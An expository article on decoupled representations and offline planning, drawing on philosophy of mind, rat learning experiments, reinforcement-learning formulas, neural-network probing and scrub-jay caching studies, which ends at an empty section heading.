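# Decoupled representation and offline planning in animals and trained neural networks

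## What decoupled representation and offline planning mean

A decoupled representation is an internal state of an animal or machine that can be active when the thing it represents is absent, or that can guide many different actions instead of a single fixed one. Offline planning means using such states to work out the consequences of possible actions, before or instead of taking them, and choosing based on those consequences. For example, a chess player plans offline when they see, without moving a piece, that taking a pawn would lose them a rook, and decide not to take it. Biologists have looked for this ability in birds that store food, in spiders and bats on their way to a goal, and in the brains of rats at a fork in a maze. Computer scientists have looked for it in neural networks that play games, solve puzzles or write text. Some philosophers hold that it distinguishes agents from systems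 that merely react.

In all these fields, a simpler process can often produce the same behaviour as planning. Most of the vocabulary exists to distinguish the two.

### From the frog to something like belief

When a frog sees a fly, it turns its head and snaps out its tongue. According to Papineau (2004), in *Friendly Thoughts on the Evolution of Cognition*, the sensory states that trigger this response never lead to any other. He offers them as an example of what the philosopher Ruth Millikan calls pushmi-pullyu states. The name comes from the two-headed animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories, and it fits because these states both describe a situation and direct a response to it.

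Millikan (1995), in *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, starts from Elizabeth Anscombe's remark about grocery lists. If the list and the bag don't match, the error is in the list when the list is an inventory, and in the bag's contents when the list is for shopping. A pushmi-pullyu state describes and directs at once, with no division between the two jobs. Millikan's plainest example is a hen's food call, which both describes (food here, now) and directs (come and eat). The chicks can come when they hear it without first forming a belief about food, consulting a wish to eat and drawing a conclusion.

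In *Thought in a Hostile World* (2003), Kim Sterelny proposes that evolution could get from states like these to states like beliefs through a sequence of improvements, which Spurrett (2015) retraces in *The Natural History of Desire*. The sequence begins with a detection system, a mechanism that links one environmental signal to one response. For example, when hair cells on a cockroach's head register a puff of air, the cockroach runs. Another example, from Browne's *The Evolution of the Human Mind*, is ants that carry their dead out of the nest in direct response to oleic acid, which decaying ants give off.

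Detection systems take few resources to build and work well wherever the signal is reliable. Sterelny calls such an environment informationally transparent. Other animals often make the environment less transparent. Some predators, for example, copy the flashes that fireflies use to find mates, and eat the fireflies that come. An animal under that kind of pressure can benefit from requiring better evidence before it responds. Sterelny calls this improvement on the input side robust tracking. Reed-warblers, for example, often have cuckoo eggs laid in their nests. They decide whether to throw out an egg based on its size, colour and shape, when it appeared, and whether a cuckoo has been near the nest.

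Response breadth is an improvement on the output side, where one representation helps to guide several behaviours. An animal that has registered a predator may flee, approach or carry on with more vigilance, perhaps depending on its own condition. Sterelny calls a representation decoupled when it combines robust tracking with response breadth. Such states track the world but "do not have the function of controlling particular behaviors", and he regards them as belief-like. Spurrett cautions that perhaps no real animal has a pure detection system, and treats it as a useful idealisation, which seems right. The sequence is more a scale for comparing control systems than a record of the order in which they evolved.

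### Independence from the stimulus, independence of the response

Response breadth concerns what a state leads to. *Cued and Detached Representations in Animal Cognition* (Gärdenfors, 1995) draws a useful distinction about a separate matter, what activates the state. A cued representation stands for something in the present situation, or at least something in a recent situation triggered it. For example, a cat hears crunching in a closet and represents a mouse. A detached representation stands for something that isn't present, and nothing in a recent situation triggered it. Gärdenfors's example is a chimpanzee that walks away from a termite hill, breaks off a twig, strips the leaves, comes back and fishes for termites with it. He thinks nobody can explain this without supposing that the chimpanzee represented the stick and its use before making it. He allows that detachment comes in degrees.

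A state is *stimulus-decoupled* if it can be active without its object being present, and *response-decoupled* if it can guide many different actions. Either can occur without the other. When an animal sees a predator and picks among several defences, its state is response-decoupled even though the predator is in full view. Millikan's discussion of honeybees provides the reverse case. There is evidence that bees have an inner map of their surroundings, and that another bee's dance leads them to mark the nectar's position on it. The mark is stimulus-decoupled because the nectar is out of sight. (Under Gärdenfors's stricter standard, it still counts as cued because the dance has only just triggered it.) But Millikan argues that if a bee only ever uses the mark to fly there and collect nectar, the mark is itself a pushmi-pullyu state. A person's belief that there is an umbrella in the hall closet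 is decoupled in both ways. It can be active while the person is on a beach, and it can help them keep dry or work out whether a friend has returned the umbrella.

### The vervet and the eagle

Sterelny's opening example of response breadth is a vervet monkey that recognises a martial eagle and, depending on circumstances, hides, gets ready to fight or merely becomes more alert. Matteo Mameli and Peter Godfrey-Smith raised an objection, which Sterelny records in a footnote and Papineau sets out. The monkey may have three representations (eagle far away, eagle in the middle distance, eagle about to strike), each with its own fixed response, rather than one representation with three possible responses. The apparently flexible use of one state would then be finer perception triggering several frog-like reflexes.

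Sterelny replies that the representation of a martial eagle as such is still not tied to any one response, even if finer states exist alongside it. Papineau grants this. But the reply makes a state's response breadth depend on how coarsely one describes the state, and an observer can nearly always find a finer description under which the breadth disappears.

Papineau therefore proposes instead that a representation is decoupled if it leads to different actions when combined with different motivations. For example, an animal that recognises a fruit tree lies down in its shade when hot and climbs it for food when hungry. Adding detail to the perception does not remove this sort of decoupling, since the tree can look the same on both occasions. This is still response decoupling, but the variety in the responses must come from differences in motivation.

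How common decoupled representations are depends on the criterion. Sterelny conjectured that they may have appeared only when great apes began to keep track of one another's mental states. By Papineau's criterion they should be much more widespread, and Christensen (2009), in *The decoupled representation theory of the evolution of cognition*, argues that they are ubiquitous among multicellular animals. But Papineau warns against taking them for granted. An animal might use one visual pathway to perceive shadow and seek shade, and another to perceive fruit and climb. Frogs seem to work roughly like that. They use different visual information to catch prey, avoid obstacles and leap away from looming threats, and lesions can impair some of these abilities and spare others.

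### Testing what an animal has learned

This can be tested by studying how an animal learns. In stimulus-response learning, an animal learns to connect a stimulus with an action but stores nothing about what the action achieves. In response-outcome learning, it also stores which outcome the action brings. Papineau imagines a rat that, when a bell rings, presses a lever if hungry and pulls a chain if thirsty. The rat's representation of the bell meets his criterion, and he argues that the rat could acquire this behavior only through response-outcome learning.

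That last step may not follow. An animal can detect its own hunger and thirst, so they could be part of the stimulus. A rat rewarded often enough in both conditions might connect "bell while hungry" with the lever and "bell while thirsty" with the chain, without storing any information about food or water. This is the same objection as in the vervet case, except that the animal is now making finer distinctions about its own body. To rule this out, an experimenter has to change the value of the outcome after training, then observe what the animal does before it has any chance to learn again.

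Psychologists call this the outcome-devaluation test. In the classic version, which Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson published in 1981, hungry rats pressed a lever for one kind of food pellet and received another kind regardless of what they did. The experimenters then removed the lever and made the rats ill with lithium chloride after they ate one of the two foods, until they refused it. For some rats this was the food they had worked for, and for others it was the other food. Finally, the experimenters returned the lever, but pressing it no longer produced food.

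Rats that had come to dislike the food they worked for pressed the lever less than rats that had come to dislike the free food. Both groups had eaten both foods in the same box and had been ill, so general queasiness cannot explain the difference. New learning about the lever cannot explain it either, because pressing produced no pellets during the test. The rats must have stored a link between pressing and the particular food it had produced, and combined that link with the food's new value, because a rat with only a stimulus-response link would have gone on pressing.

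Extended training can remove the effect. Adams reported in 1982 that rats that had made 100 rewarded presses pressed less once they no longer wanted the food, while rats that had made 500 kept pressing. The test therefore classifies an action only at a given stage of practice, and the same rat can know the outcome of one action while performing another from habit. A positive result also shows only limited foresight, because it involves one action and one outcome, a single step ahead.

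### What "offline" adds

A map can guide action during a journey or before it, and only its use before the journey is offline in the sense that matters for planning. Gładziejewski (2015), in *Explaining Cognitive Phenomena with Internal Representations*, illustrates the difference with a toy car that has to get through an S-shaped track. Inside the car, a rudder runs along an S-shaped groove and turns the steering wheel. Neither the groove nor the steering wheel has any causal contact with the track, so the groove stands in for the track, and Gładziejewski calls it weakly decouplable. But the groove is useful only while the car as a whole is on the track. If the car also contained a miniature of itself, some miniature tracks and a choice of grooves, it could try each groove before setting off and drive with the one that worked. A representation is strongly decouplable if it can do its job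 while the whole system is out of contact with what it represents. The requirement that a genuine representation be usable in its object's absence comes partly from a 1999 paper by Andy Clark and Rick Grush, whose main example was the emulator, a mechanism from the control of movement.

Grush (2004), in *The emulation theory of representation*, describes the emulator in detail. When the brain moves an arm, motor centres send a command to the muscles, and news of the result comes back from the senses with a delay. An emulator, or forward model, is a circuit that takes the same input as the body and gives much the same output. It receives a copy of the command (the efference copy) and produces a prediction of the feedback before the real feedback arrives. Grush formulates this with a Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating the state of a changing system from noisy measurements. In simplified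 form:

r\*(t) = V r\*(t−1) + e(t) + K c(t)

Here r\* is the estimated state of the body, V describes how that state changes by itself, and e(t) is the effect of the copied command. The correction c(t) would make the estimate fully match the senses, and the gain K sets how much of that correction to apply. K should be low when the senses are unreliable and high when the prediction is unreliable.

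Running the emulator offline requires two changes. The gain goes to zero, so that the senses no longer correct the estimate, and something blocks the motor command before it reaches the muscles. The motor centres then drive only the emulator, which produces imagery, or mock sensations of a movement the body is not making. Grush compares this to a pilot in a flight simulator. He compares the rival theory, that activity in the motor centres is enough by itself to produce imagery, to a pilot waving hands and feet in an empty room.

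The evidence for online use of the emulator is better than the evidence for offline use. In 1995, Daniel Wolpert and colleagues asked people to judge where their unseen hand was after movements of different durations. People overestimated how far the hand had gone, and the error grew for movements of up to about one second and shrank for longer ones. This pattern would be expected if a prediction drifts until feedback corrects it. The result supports the existence of the emulator but doesn't show whether anyone runs it offline, without moving. For offline use, Grush cites scans that show many motor areas active while people imagine moving, and findings that imagined movements take about as long as real ones. He acknowledges that the rival theory also predicts these results.

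A system that imagines a reach before making it gains nothing unless the imagined result could change what it does. Grush (2002), in *An introduction to the main principles of emulation*, describes the step from imagery to planning as running several candidate movements through the emulator and selecting one by its outcome. Gärdenfors uses a fuller criterion, taken from Agneta Gulz, under which an animal plans if it has representations of a goal and a starting situation and can generate a representation of a partially ordered set of its own actions that leads from the start to the goal. He also distinguishes planning for present needs from planning for future ones. In 1995 he thought only humans could plan for future needs, a view that experiments on food-storing birds soon challenged.

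### Values, models and a thirsty rat

Reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that studies how systems can learn from reward, has exact terms for most of this. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for each situation, or state. The *return* is the total reward from now on, usually with later rewards counted for less. The *value* of a state or an action is the return expected from it. A *transition model* gives the probability that action a in state s will lead to state s′. The looser term *world model* covers transition models but also state models, which represent only how things are now, not how actions would change them. Grush's emulator is a transition model for the body. He notes that it could be as crude as a table of past commands and their results.

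Model-free learning does without a transition model. After each action the learner shifts the stored value Q of that action toward what it has just received:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)]

The reward is r, the learning rate α sets the size of the shift, γ is the discount on later rewards, and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in the next state. To choose, the learner compares stored values. A model-based learner instead stores what leads to what, and computes the choice when it needs one:

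a\* = argmaxₐ Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) [R(s′) + γV(s′)]

For each action, the agent considers every state the action might lead to. It adds the reward in that state to the discounted value of continuing from there, then weights the sum by the state's probability. The total of these weighted sums is the action's predicted return, and the agent picks the action with the highest predicted return.

A small example shows how model-free learning and planning differ. A maze has one junction, with food at the end of the left arm and water at the end of the right. A rat that is hungry but not thirsty runs to each arm four times. In this condition, food is worth 10 to the rat and water is worth 1. The learning rate α is 0.5, and all values start at zero. Each run ends at the reward, so the terms for later value are zero. Over the four runs to each arm, the model-free value of turning left rises to 5, 7.5, 8.75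 and then 9.38, while the value of turning right reaches only 0.94. A planner with the same experience stores that left leads to food and right leads to water.

Now the experimenter lets the rat eat its fill and withholds water, so food is worth 1 and water 10. The model-free learner still uses its old values and turns left. The planner multiplies each outcome's probability, here 1, by its present worth. It gets 1 for left and 10 for right, and turns right on the first attempt.

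| Learner | Value of left | Value of right | First choice when thirsty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-free | 9.38 | 0.94 | Left |
| Planner | 1 | 10 | Right |
| Model-free, after replaying each outcome once at its new worth | 5.19 | 5.47 | Right |

Only the first choice is diagnostic, because the model-free learner can update its values on later runs. One thirsty run to each arm would bring them to 5.19 for left and 5.47 for right, after which this learner would turn right as well. (If it always took the arm with the higher value, it would keep turning left, because the value of left sinks toward 1 and never falls below the 0.94 stored for right.) Adams and Dickinson withheld the pellets in their final test to prevent this kind of relearning. Storing separate values for hungry and thirsty runs wouldn't help the model-free learner with the first choice. It has never run the maze thirsty, so its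 thirsty values are both zero and it can only guess. If it had trained in both conditions, it would choose correctly every time without a transition model.

The last row of the table is replay-based learning, which falls between the other two. The learner records past steps and, while it rests, runs them through the model-free update again. If it recorded "left led to food" and rates food by its present thirst, replaying each arm once is enough to reverse its preference. If it recorded "left brought 10", as many computer programs do, replay only strengthens the old choice. A learner that has replayed the first kind of record behaves at the junction exactly like a planner, although it did its computing earlier and now only compares two stored numbers. Behaviour alone cannot distinguish the two, which is one reason to record from the brain. Neuroscientists also use the word *replay* for brief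 bursts in which rat hippocampal cells that normally fire at particular places fire in the order of a path the rat is not then walking. Whether these bursts carry out replay-based learning is an empirical question, despite the shared name.

*Look-ahead* means representing particular future actions or states and using them to choose the present action. *Search* is look-ahead that generates several possible continuations, evaluates them and compares them. The planner in the maze searches, though only one step deep, because it works out both arms. A rat that imagined only the right arm with its water, and turned right because of it, would be looking ahead without searching. Each imagined sequence of actions and resulting states is a *rollout*. Full search soon takes a lot of computation, because ten junctions in a row with two arms each make 1,024 routes. Practical systems therefore follow some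 branches for a few steps and use a stored value in place of the rest, as V(s′) does in the formula. Since a system that searches usually relies on learned values too, finding good stored values doesn't show that a system isn't searching.

### Reading and changing a network's internal activity

Researchers can inspect every part of an artificial neural network, though this answers fewer questions than one might hope. A network passes its input through layers of simple units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of numbers from the previous layer and applies a fixed function to it. For a given input, a layer's outputs form a list of numbers, often thousands long. These numbers, called activations, are the network's inner state at that layer.

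A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a given fact from a network's activations. Suppose a network steers a simulated rat through pictures of mazes, and a researcher wants to know whether one of its layers encodes which arm holds the water. The researcher records the layer's activations h for many mazes, labels each maze left or right, and fits weights w and a constant b so that w·h + b is positive when the water is on the right and negative when it is on the left. If the probe classifies new mazes correctly, the layer carries the information.

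A probe may be able to read the water's position from a network that does not use that information. The picture shows where the water is, and an early layer may simply retain much of the picture. Suppose a unit copies the relevant patch of the image, but its connections to all later layers have a weight of zero. A probe could read the water's position perfectly from that unit, yet the unit would have no effect on anything the network did. A more powerful probe may also do the computing itself. Given an accurate copy of the picture and enough layers, it could learn to solve the maze, so its success would be weak evidence that the network had solved it.

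Philosophers know this problem from an argument by William Ramsey, which Ward (2026) restates in *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*. A state does not represent a condition just because it reliably responds to it. The immune system reliably responds to infections, but nobody thinks its role is to represent them. Whether a state represents something also depends on how the rest of the system uses it.

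Researchers usually test whether a network uses the information by intervening on it. They change the activations while the picture stays the same, for example by pushing h along the direction w until the probe's reading flips from right to left, or by swapping in activations from a maze with the water on the other side. If the network now steers left, the information was guiding its behaviour. Gładziejewski applies the same reasoning to his toy car, where reshaping the groove changes the car's success on the track. The behaviour has to change in the predicted way, because almost any damage will alter what a network does. A random edit of the same size makes a good comparison. If the predicted change doesn't occur, the result is harder to interpret, because the network may hold a second copy of the information in another layer that the edit missed.

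Even a clean success in this example would show only that the network uses a state model, because the water's position is part of the maze's current state. To show that the network looks ahead, researchers would have to edit its representation of a later move or a state not yet reached, and find that its present action changes accordingly.

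## Experiments on birds that store food for later

Researchers can control which foods a jay stores, what it finds when it comes back, and how hungry it is each time, but they cannot edit its expectations the way they can edit a network's activations. Members of the crow family suit this approach because many of them cache food, hiding it item by item and returning hours or months later. *Computational models of episodic-like memory in food-caching birds* (Brea, Clayton and Gerstner, 2023) reports that wild nutcrackers and jays recover between 50% and 99% of their caches, using visual cues rather than smell.

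Birds benefit from storing food only later, but they may do it from an urge to hide things rather than by planning. Scrub-jays with no suitable food will hide stones. The experiments therefore test whether jays adjust what they store, and where, to conditions they will face only when they return.

### What, where and when

A jay that plans its stores has to remember how earlier stores turned out, so the research began with memory. In 1998 Nicola Clayton and Anthony Dickinson reported an experiment with scrub-jays, which prefer wax worms (moth larvae) to peanuts. On some trials a bird hid peanuts in one side of a sand-filled tray, hid worms in the other side 120 hours later, and got the tray back four hours after that. On other trials it hid the worms first, so they had been buried for 124 hours when it got the tray back. During training, one group of birds learned that worms had rotted by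 then. For the test, the experimenters removed all the food and replaced the sand so that the birds could not search by sight or smell.

Four of the five birds in this group first probed the worm side when the worms would have been four hours old. All five first probed the peanut side when the worms would have been 124 hours old. For a control group, the experimenters had always secretly replaced the old worms with fresh ones, and these birds went to the worm side first after either delay. The switch to peanuts therefore came from what the birds had learned about rotting. If jays simply forgot worms faster than peanuts, the control group would have switched too.

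Clayton and Dickinson called this ability episodic-like memory. The bird remembers what it hid, where and how long ago, but its behaviour cannot show whether it consciously relives the event, as people do. The memory is stimulus-decoupled because the worms are out of sight, though by Gärdenfors's standard it is still cued, because the bird is looking at the tray it used. The bird uses the memory to decide where to dig now, so the experiment tests memory rather than planning.

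One weakness of the design is that a bird with only two places to search will end up in one whenever it avoids the other. In *Revisiting episodic-like memory in scrub jays*, Worsfold, Clayton and Cheke (2025) reported a version with four trays, two of which the birds could not use for caching. The delays were four and 76 hours, and pine nuts replaced peanuts. Eleven jays began the study in 2013, but only four completed both tests. Most of the others would not cache both foods or stopped caching during training.

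After four hours, all four birds went first to the worm tray, compared with one in four expected by chance. After 76 hours, one went first to the pine nuts, one to the worms and two to trays they had never used. Four more birds completed only the long-delay test. With them included, three of eight birds went first to the pine nuts, which is close to chance. Over the full 20 minutes, the birds searched most for worms after the short delay and for pine nuts after the long one, but this pattern was not statistically significant (p = 0.27).

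Worsfold and colleagues did find a significant effect when they separated pokes, in which the bird drives its beak into one spot, from sideways swipes. Pokes favoured the worm tray specifically after the short delay (p = 0.008). The team had predicted that pokes would be the more sensitive measure, but it ran many tests on four birds, so one clear result is weak evidence. They regard the study as adding confidence to the earlier findings. It does support the claim that jays remember which trays they used. It adds less support for the claim that jays remember when they stored the food, because the birds could also have lost interest in the worms as their memory of them faded. The best answer to that objection is still the control group from 1998.

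Repeated trials may also teach a bird what it will need to remember. *Eurasian jays (Garrulus glandarius) show episodic-like memory through the incidental encoding* (2024) addressed this problem by unexpectedly testing the jays on details they had been given no reason to memorise.

### Breakfast in one room only

Gärdenfors's 1995 view that only humans plan for future needs is known in psychology as the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, a hungry animal may go to great lengths to get food, but only humans can set aside their present motivation and act for a need they will have later. A squirrel that stores nuts in autumn would be following a fixed routine or responding to its present state.

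*Bird-brained jays can plan for the future* (Yong, 2008) describes the best-known test, which Caroline Raby and colleagues published in 2007. Eight western scrub-jays lived in cages with three rooms in a row. Every evening they ate powdered pine nuts, which a jay cannot cache. They had no food overnight, and in the morning the experimenters put them in one of the two end rooms for two hours. They always found breakfast in one end room and never in the other. After three mornings in each room, the birds received whole pine nuts one evening and could store them in sand-filled trays in both end rooms.

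*Time in mind*, a 2026 review, reports that the jays stored an average of about 16.3 items in the room without breakfast and 5.4 in the room with it, a significant difference (t = 3.01 with 7 degrees of freedom, p = 0.02). The powder is essential to the design because it kept the birds from caching in either room before that evening, so they could not have learned from the result of doing so. For the same reason, there was only one test evening, and each jay contributed a single pair of counts.

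Raby saw that the birds might have stored more food in the empty room because they associated it with hunger, without any expectation about the next morning. In the second experiment, both rooms therefore had breakfast, peanuts in one and dog kibble in the other. On the test evening, the jays received both foods in a form they could store. According to Science News Explores' *A meal plan for birds*, they put more peanuts in the kibble room and more kibble in the peanut room. Since the birds had eaten in both rooms, they should not have associated either one with hunger in general.

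### Storing food the bird does not yet want

These experiments left open whether a jay can provide for an appetite that conflicts with its present one. In 2007 Sergio Correia, Dickinson and Clayton tested this using specific satiety, in which an animal that has just eaten its fill of one food loses its appetite for that food but not for others. A jay full of peanuts also caches fewer peanuts. If experimenters feed a jay peanuts before it caches and kibble before it recovers its caches, it will want kibble while caching and peanuts when it returns. Its present appetite would therefore lead it to store the wrong food.

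On the first trial, the jays cached less of the food they had just eaten. On the second and third trials, the jays that would want that food at recovery switched towards caching it. Lucy Cheke and Clayton reported in 2012 that Eurasian jays could plan their caching for two separate recoveries at which they would want different foods. *Is episodic-like memory like episodic memory?*, a 2024 review, treats the two studies as clear evidence against the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis. It adds that squirrel monkeys have also passed a test of this kind, while rats and rhesus macaques seem to have failed.

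According to *Indicators and Criteria of Consciousness in Animals and Intelligent Machines*, Thomas Suddendorf and Michael Corballis objected that the scrub-jays had not preferred to store the food that would become more desirable.

The later trials also cannot distinguish planning from simpler learning by reinforcement. The jays changed what they cached only after recovering cached food. A planner would need that experience, since on the first day it could not know what the experimenters would feed it later. But the same recovery also gave the birds a better reward for having cached one food than for having cached the other, and a simpler learner could change what it cached in response to that difference.

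### Two explanations without foresight

*Testing two competing hypotheses for Eurasian jays' caching for the future* (Amodio, Brea and colleagues, 2021) sets out two ways in which jays could do all this without representing the future. In the first, mnemonic association, the jay learns when it recovers food. If it digs up a peanut it now wants and remembers hiding it, the reward strengthens its tendency to hide peanuts there, and it hides more peanuts next time. This requires a good memory of what it hid, where and when, because the reward may come days after the action. But the jay does not work out anything about the future when it caches.

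Mnemonic association can explain the satiety experiments and an earlier finding that scrub-jays stop caching a food that has always gone bad by the time they recover it. It cannot explain Raby's experiments, because those jays had no earlier caches in the test rooms to learn from.

The psychologist Sara Shettleworth proposed compensatory caching, which easily explains these results. On this account, jays tend to store a food in places where they have not usually found it. This would spread supplies over an area, so a thief that raids one kind of food would be less likely to get all of it. Field observations of wild American crows provide some support. Observers never saw the crows cache walnuts near the trees the nuts came from, and the crows carried them up to two kilometres first. A jay with this tendency would put pine nuts in the room without breakfast, and peanuts in the kibble room,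 even if it did not know where it would wake up.

| Finding | Mnemonic association | Compensatory caching |
|---|---|---|
| Jays cache more where there was no breakfast (Raby) | Fails, as the birds had no earlier caches there | Explains it |
| Jays cache in each room the food it lacked (Raby) | Fails for the same reason | Explains it |
| Jays come to cache what they will want at recovery (Correia; Cheke and Clayton) | Explains it | Fails, as the change follows appetite, not place |
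| Jays stop caching food that always goes bad | Explains it | Fails, as the change follows the food's condition |
| Jays avoid a tray from which their caches vanished (de Kort) | Explains it | Predicts the opposite |

The experiment in the last row, by Selvino de Kort and colleagues, shows that the two explanations are hard to reconcile. Jays could cache worms in tray A, while a transparent cover closed tray B. For one group, the experimenters then moved the worms from A to B before uncovering both trays. After two such rounds, the jays could cache in either tray. The jays whose worms had been moved cached mainly in B, while a control group whose worms had stayed in place cached mainly in A. If the jays in the first group had been compensating, they should have preferred A, where they had found nothing.

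Amodio and colleagues regard the two mechanisms as complementary and point out that together they explain every published result. This is a problem for the planning interpretation. But the two mechanisms together could also explain almost any other result, because they allow a bird to return to successful places sometimes and avoid well-stocked ones at other times. Anyone who relies on both therefore has to state in advance which will prevail in a given experiment.

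### A schedule on which the explanations disagree

Amodio and colleagues then designed a test in which planning and compensatory caching would lead a jay to different places. Eurasian jays visited one of three compartments each day for nine days. The compartment changed on a three-day cycle and the food on a two-day cycle. In the second of two experiments, some of the birds had the following schedule. Days 10 to 12 are hypothetical and show what a bird would expect if it extrapolated the pattern.

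| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compartment | A | B | C | A | B | C | A | B | C | A | B | C |
| Food | yes | no | yes | no | yes | no | yes | no | yes | no | yes | no |

By the ninth day, A and C had each held food twice and B only once. A jay that compensates should therefore put most of its nuts in B. A jay that plans for the next day should expect to be in A without food, so it should cache there, or in both A and C if it provides for all three days. About three hours after the ninth visit, the birds received whole nuts and could cache in all three compartments. As in Raby's experiments, any food provided on the earlier days was powdered.

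The first experiment used peanuts and macadamia nuts in place of food and no food. Six birds took the test, but one cached nothing and another cached only one nut. The researchers calculated how probable each of 13 statistical models was given the data. A model in which each bird had its own taste in nuts and ignored the compartments had a probability of 0.997. Planning had a probability of at most 0.0014, mostly because of one bird, and compensatory caching had a probability of 0.00001.

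The second, preregistered experiment simplified the task to one food. Equal caching in all three compartments was the most probable explanation, at 0.72, against 0.16 for compensatory caching and 0.002 for planning. That makes it only 4.5 times as probable as compensatory caching, but about 360 times as probable as planning. A jay named Quito, for instance, put nine, eight and eight nuts in the three compartments.

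These results do not establish that jays do not plan. Both hypotheses depend on the birds having learned the schedule, and they may not have. Each visit lasted 15 minutes, compared with two hours in Raby's experiment, and whether a given compartment held food changed from visit to visit. Amodio and colleagues add that wild jays rarely encounter food that appears and disappears over such a short cycle. With only one test per bird, the experiment could also have missed an effect unless it was very large.

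*No evidence for future planning in Canada Jays (Perisoreus canadensis)* (2021) reports a closer repetition of Raby's procedure, in which Canada jays did the reverse of the scrub-jays and cached where food was usually available. It recommends re-evaluating "complex cognition" as an explanation of caching in jays. The two species may simply differ, and the result does not refute the original finding for scrub-jays. Still, the most striking evidence of planning in food-storing birds comes from one study of eight birds, and neither of these attempts to extend it to another species has succeeded.

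When scrub-jays that have stolen from other birds store food in front of an observer, they move it once they are alone. *Time in mind* counts this as another sign of foresight. Earlier work found that Eurasian jays protect their caches in some similar ways, but later work did not replicate those findings.

### A simulated jay that does not plan

Verbal explanations like mnemonic association don't specify details such as how strong each tendency is and how it interacts with hunger. Brea and colleagues turned the rival accounts into computer models and ran simulated birds through 28 published experiments, from which they had extracted 1,568 data points. Eleven of the experiments were on memory, 11 on planning and five on specific satiety, and one was a control. The simulated birds faced the same trays, foods, thefts and waiting times as the real ones.

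The main model, the Plastic Caching Model, has no planning component. A simulated bird attends to a random object in the cage and acts on it if the bird's preference for doing so exceeds a random threshold. Otherwise, the bird attends to something else. Three modules set these preferences.

One module tracks hunger with two variables for each food. The stomach variable s rises by the food's nutritional value whenever the bird eats an item, then falls at a constant rate to zero. The hunger variable h drops shortly after a meal and recovers more slowly. Because each food has its own pair of variables, a simulated bird that has filled up on peanuts still wants kibble, as a real bird does.

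Another module is an associative memory. When the bird hides a cricket in a tray, connections grow from units that represent the tray's appearance and position to a cricket unit in the first layer of the memory. Over the following nights, these connections move to the second layer, then the third, and so on. When the bird sees the tray again, a cricket unit becomes active, and its layer shows how old the cache is.

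This simple device can reproduce the result of an experiment that seems to require reasoning. Scrub-jays cached crickets and peanuts in a different tray on each of three days. On days four and five they recovered the contents of the first two trays and found that the crickets had rotted after three days, although in their earlier experience crickets had stayed fresh that long. On day six they got the third tray and searched less for crickets than for peanuts. The birds had hidden those crickets before learning that crickets now rotted within three days, and they had never found a rotten one in that tray.

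In the model, a three-day-old cricket in any tray activates the same fourth-layer cricket unit. The rotten crickets on days four and five weaken the connection from that unit to the urge to search. The urge is therefore already weak when the third tray activates the unit on day six, so the simulated bird applies what it learned to a new tray without drawing any inference.

The remaining module decides where to cache. It holds a weight w for every combination of food and tray, and a higher weight makes the bird more likely to hide that food there. The weights change in two ways. While a caching site is available, its weights slowly rise for every food the bird is hungry for. And when the bird tries to recover a cache, the result changes the weight that led to it, which in simplified form is:

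Δw = η × (tray unit) × (food unit) × outcome

Here η is a learning rate, and the outcome is positive for fresh food and negative for rotten or missing food. The rule is a computational version of mnemonic association. Seeing the tray reactivates the memory of what the bird hid there, so both units are active when the outcome arrives, even if the bird hid the food days earlier. In de Kort's experiment, finding tray A empty lowers the worm weight for A, and the bird switches to tray B.

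The hunger rule also accounts for Raby's experiments, in which the birds never recovered the food they stored. A bird in the room without breakfast stays hungry all morning, so the weights there rise more than in the other room. In the second experiment, a bird that has filled up on peanuts is still hungry for kibble, so the kibble weight rises in the peanut room, and likewise the peanut weight rises in the kibble room. Raby ran the second experiment to rule out a learned association between a room and hunger. It rules out an association with hunger in general, but not with hunger for a particular food.

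### The rival model with planning

For comparison, Brea and colleagues built a Planning-By-Replay Model, which has the same hunger and memory modules but replaces the caching weights with an explicit planner. It records the sequence of trays, hunger levels and successful or failed recoveries. Before caching, it finds the past moments that best match the present one and plays the record forward for a few steps. If the replayed recovery fails, the model becomes less likely to cache in that tray. This is a rollout that uses the bird's own past as the transition model. Unlike the replay in the maze example, it happens at the moment of choice.

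The researchers also removed modules from the Plastic Caching Model one after another to see which experiments depended on them.

| Model | Satiety experiments | Memory experiments | Planning experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plastic Caching | Good fit | Good fit | Good fit |
| Planning-By-Replay | Good fit | Good fit | Good fit, but no better |
| Fixed caching weights | Good fit | Good fit | Worse |
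| Also without associative memory | Good fit | Worse | Worse |
| Also without hunger | Worse | Worse | Worse |

The Plastic Caching Model reproduced the main statistical results 48–55% of the time with groups as small as the real ones, and 85–90% of the time with ten times as many birds. If the model is roughly right, about half of exact repetitions of these experiments would fail by chance alone. Brea and colleagues suggest this may explain the Canada jay result, which came from six birds. Their suggestion seems only partly convincing, because a small sample explains a missing preference better than it explains a reversed one.

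The two models fit the results of the 28 experiments equally well, so a bird could produce these results without planning, though jays may still be able to plan. The researchers have proposed a new experiment that they expect would distinguish the models with a moderate number of birds.

The simpler model's success also deserves some caution. Brea and colleagues adjusted its settings separately for each experiment. When they required one group of settings to cover all 28 experiments, neither this model nor its rivals could capture how much the results varied between experiments, perhaps because of seasonal effects. They also knew the results when they chose the learning rules. They included the hunger rule because Raby's jays had no recoveries to learn from, so its ability to explain Raby's findings is only mild support. Correctly predicting the result of an experiment that has not yet been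 run would be much stronger evidence.

The parts of the Plastic Caching Model correspond to known ways in which connections between neurons change, but the team found no simple neural circuit for the planner. This is a reason to prefer the simpler model for now, though not a strong one, because neuroscientists have recorded replay in the brains of other animals.

The model also shows that decoupled representation does not require offline planning. A simulated jay's memory of a cricket becomes active when no cricket is in view, so it is stimulus-decoupled. Whether the bird then digs depends on its hunger for crickets and its past experience with crickets of that age, which gives the memory some of the response decoupling that Papineau asks for. Yet the bird never plans offline. Brea and colleagues describe such birds as "memory-augmented stimulus-response machines". So finding that real jays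 have rich, flexible memories is not yet evidence that they plan.

### Saving a tool for later

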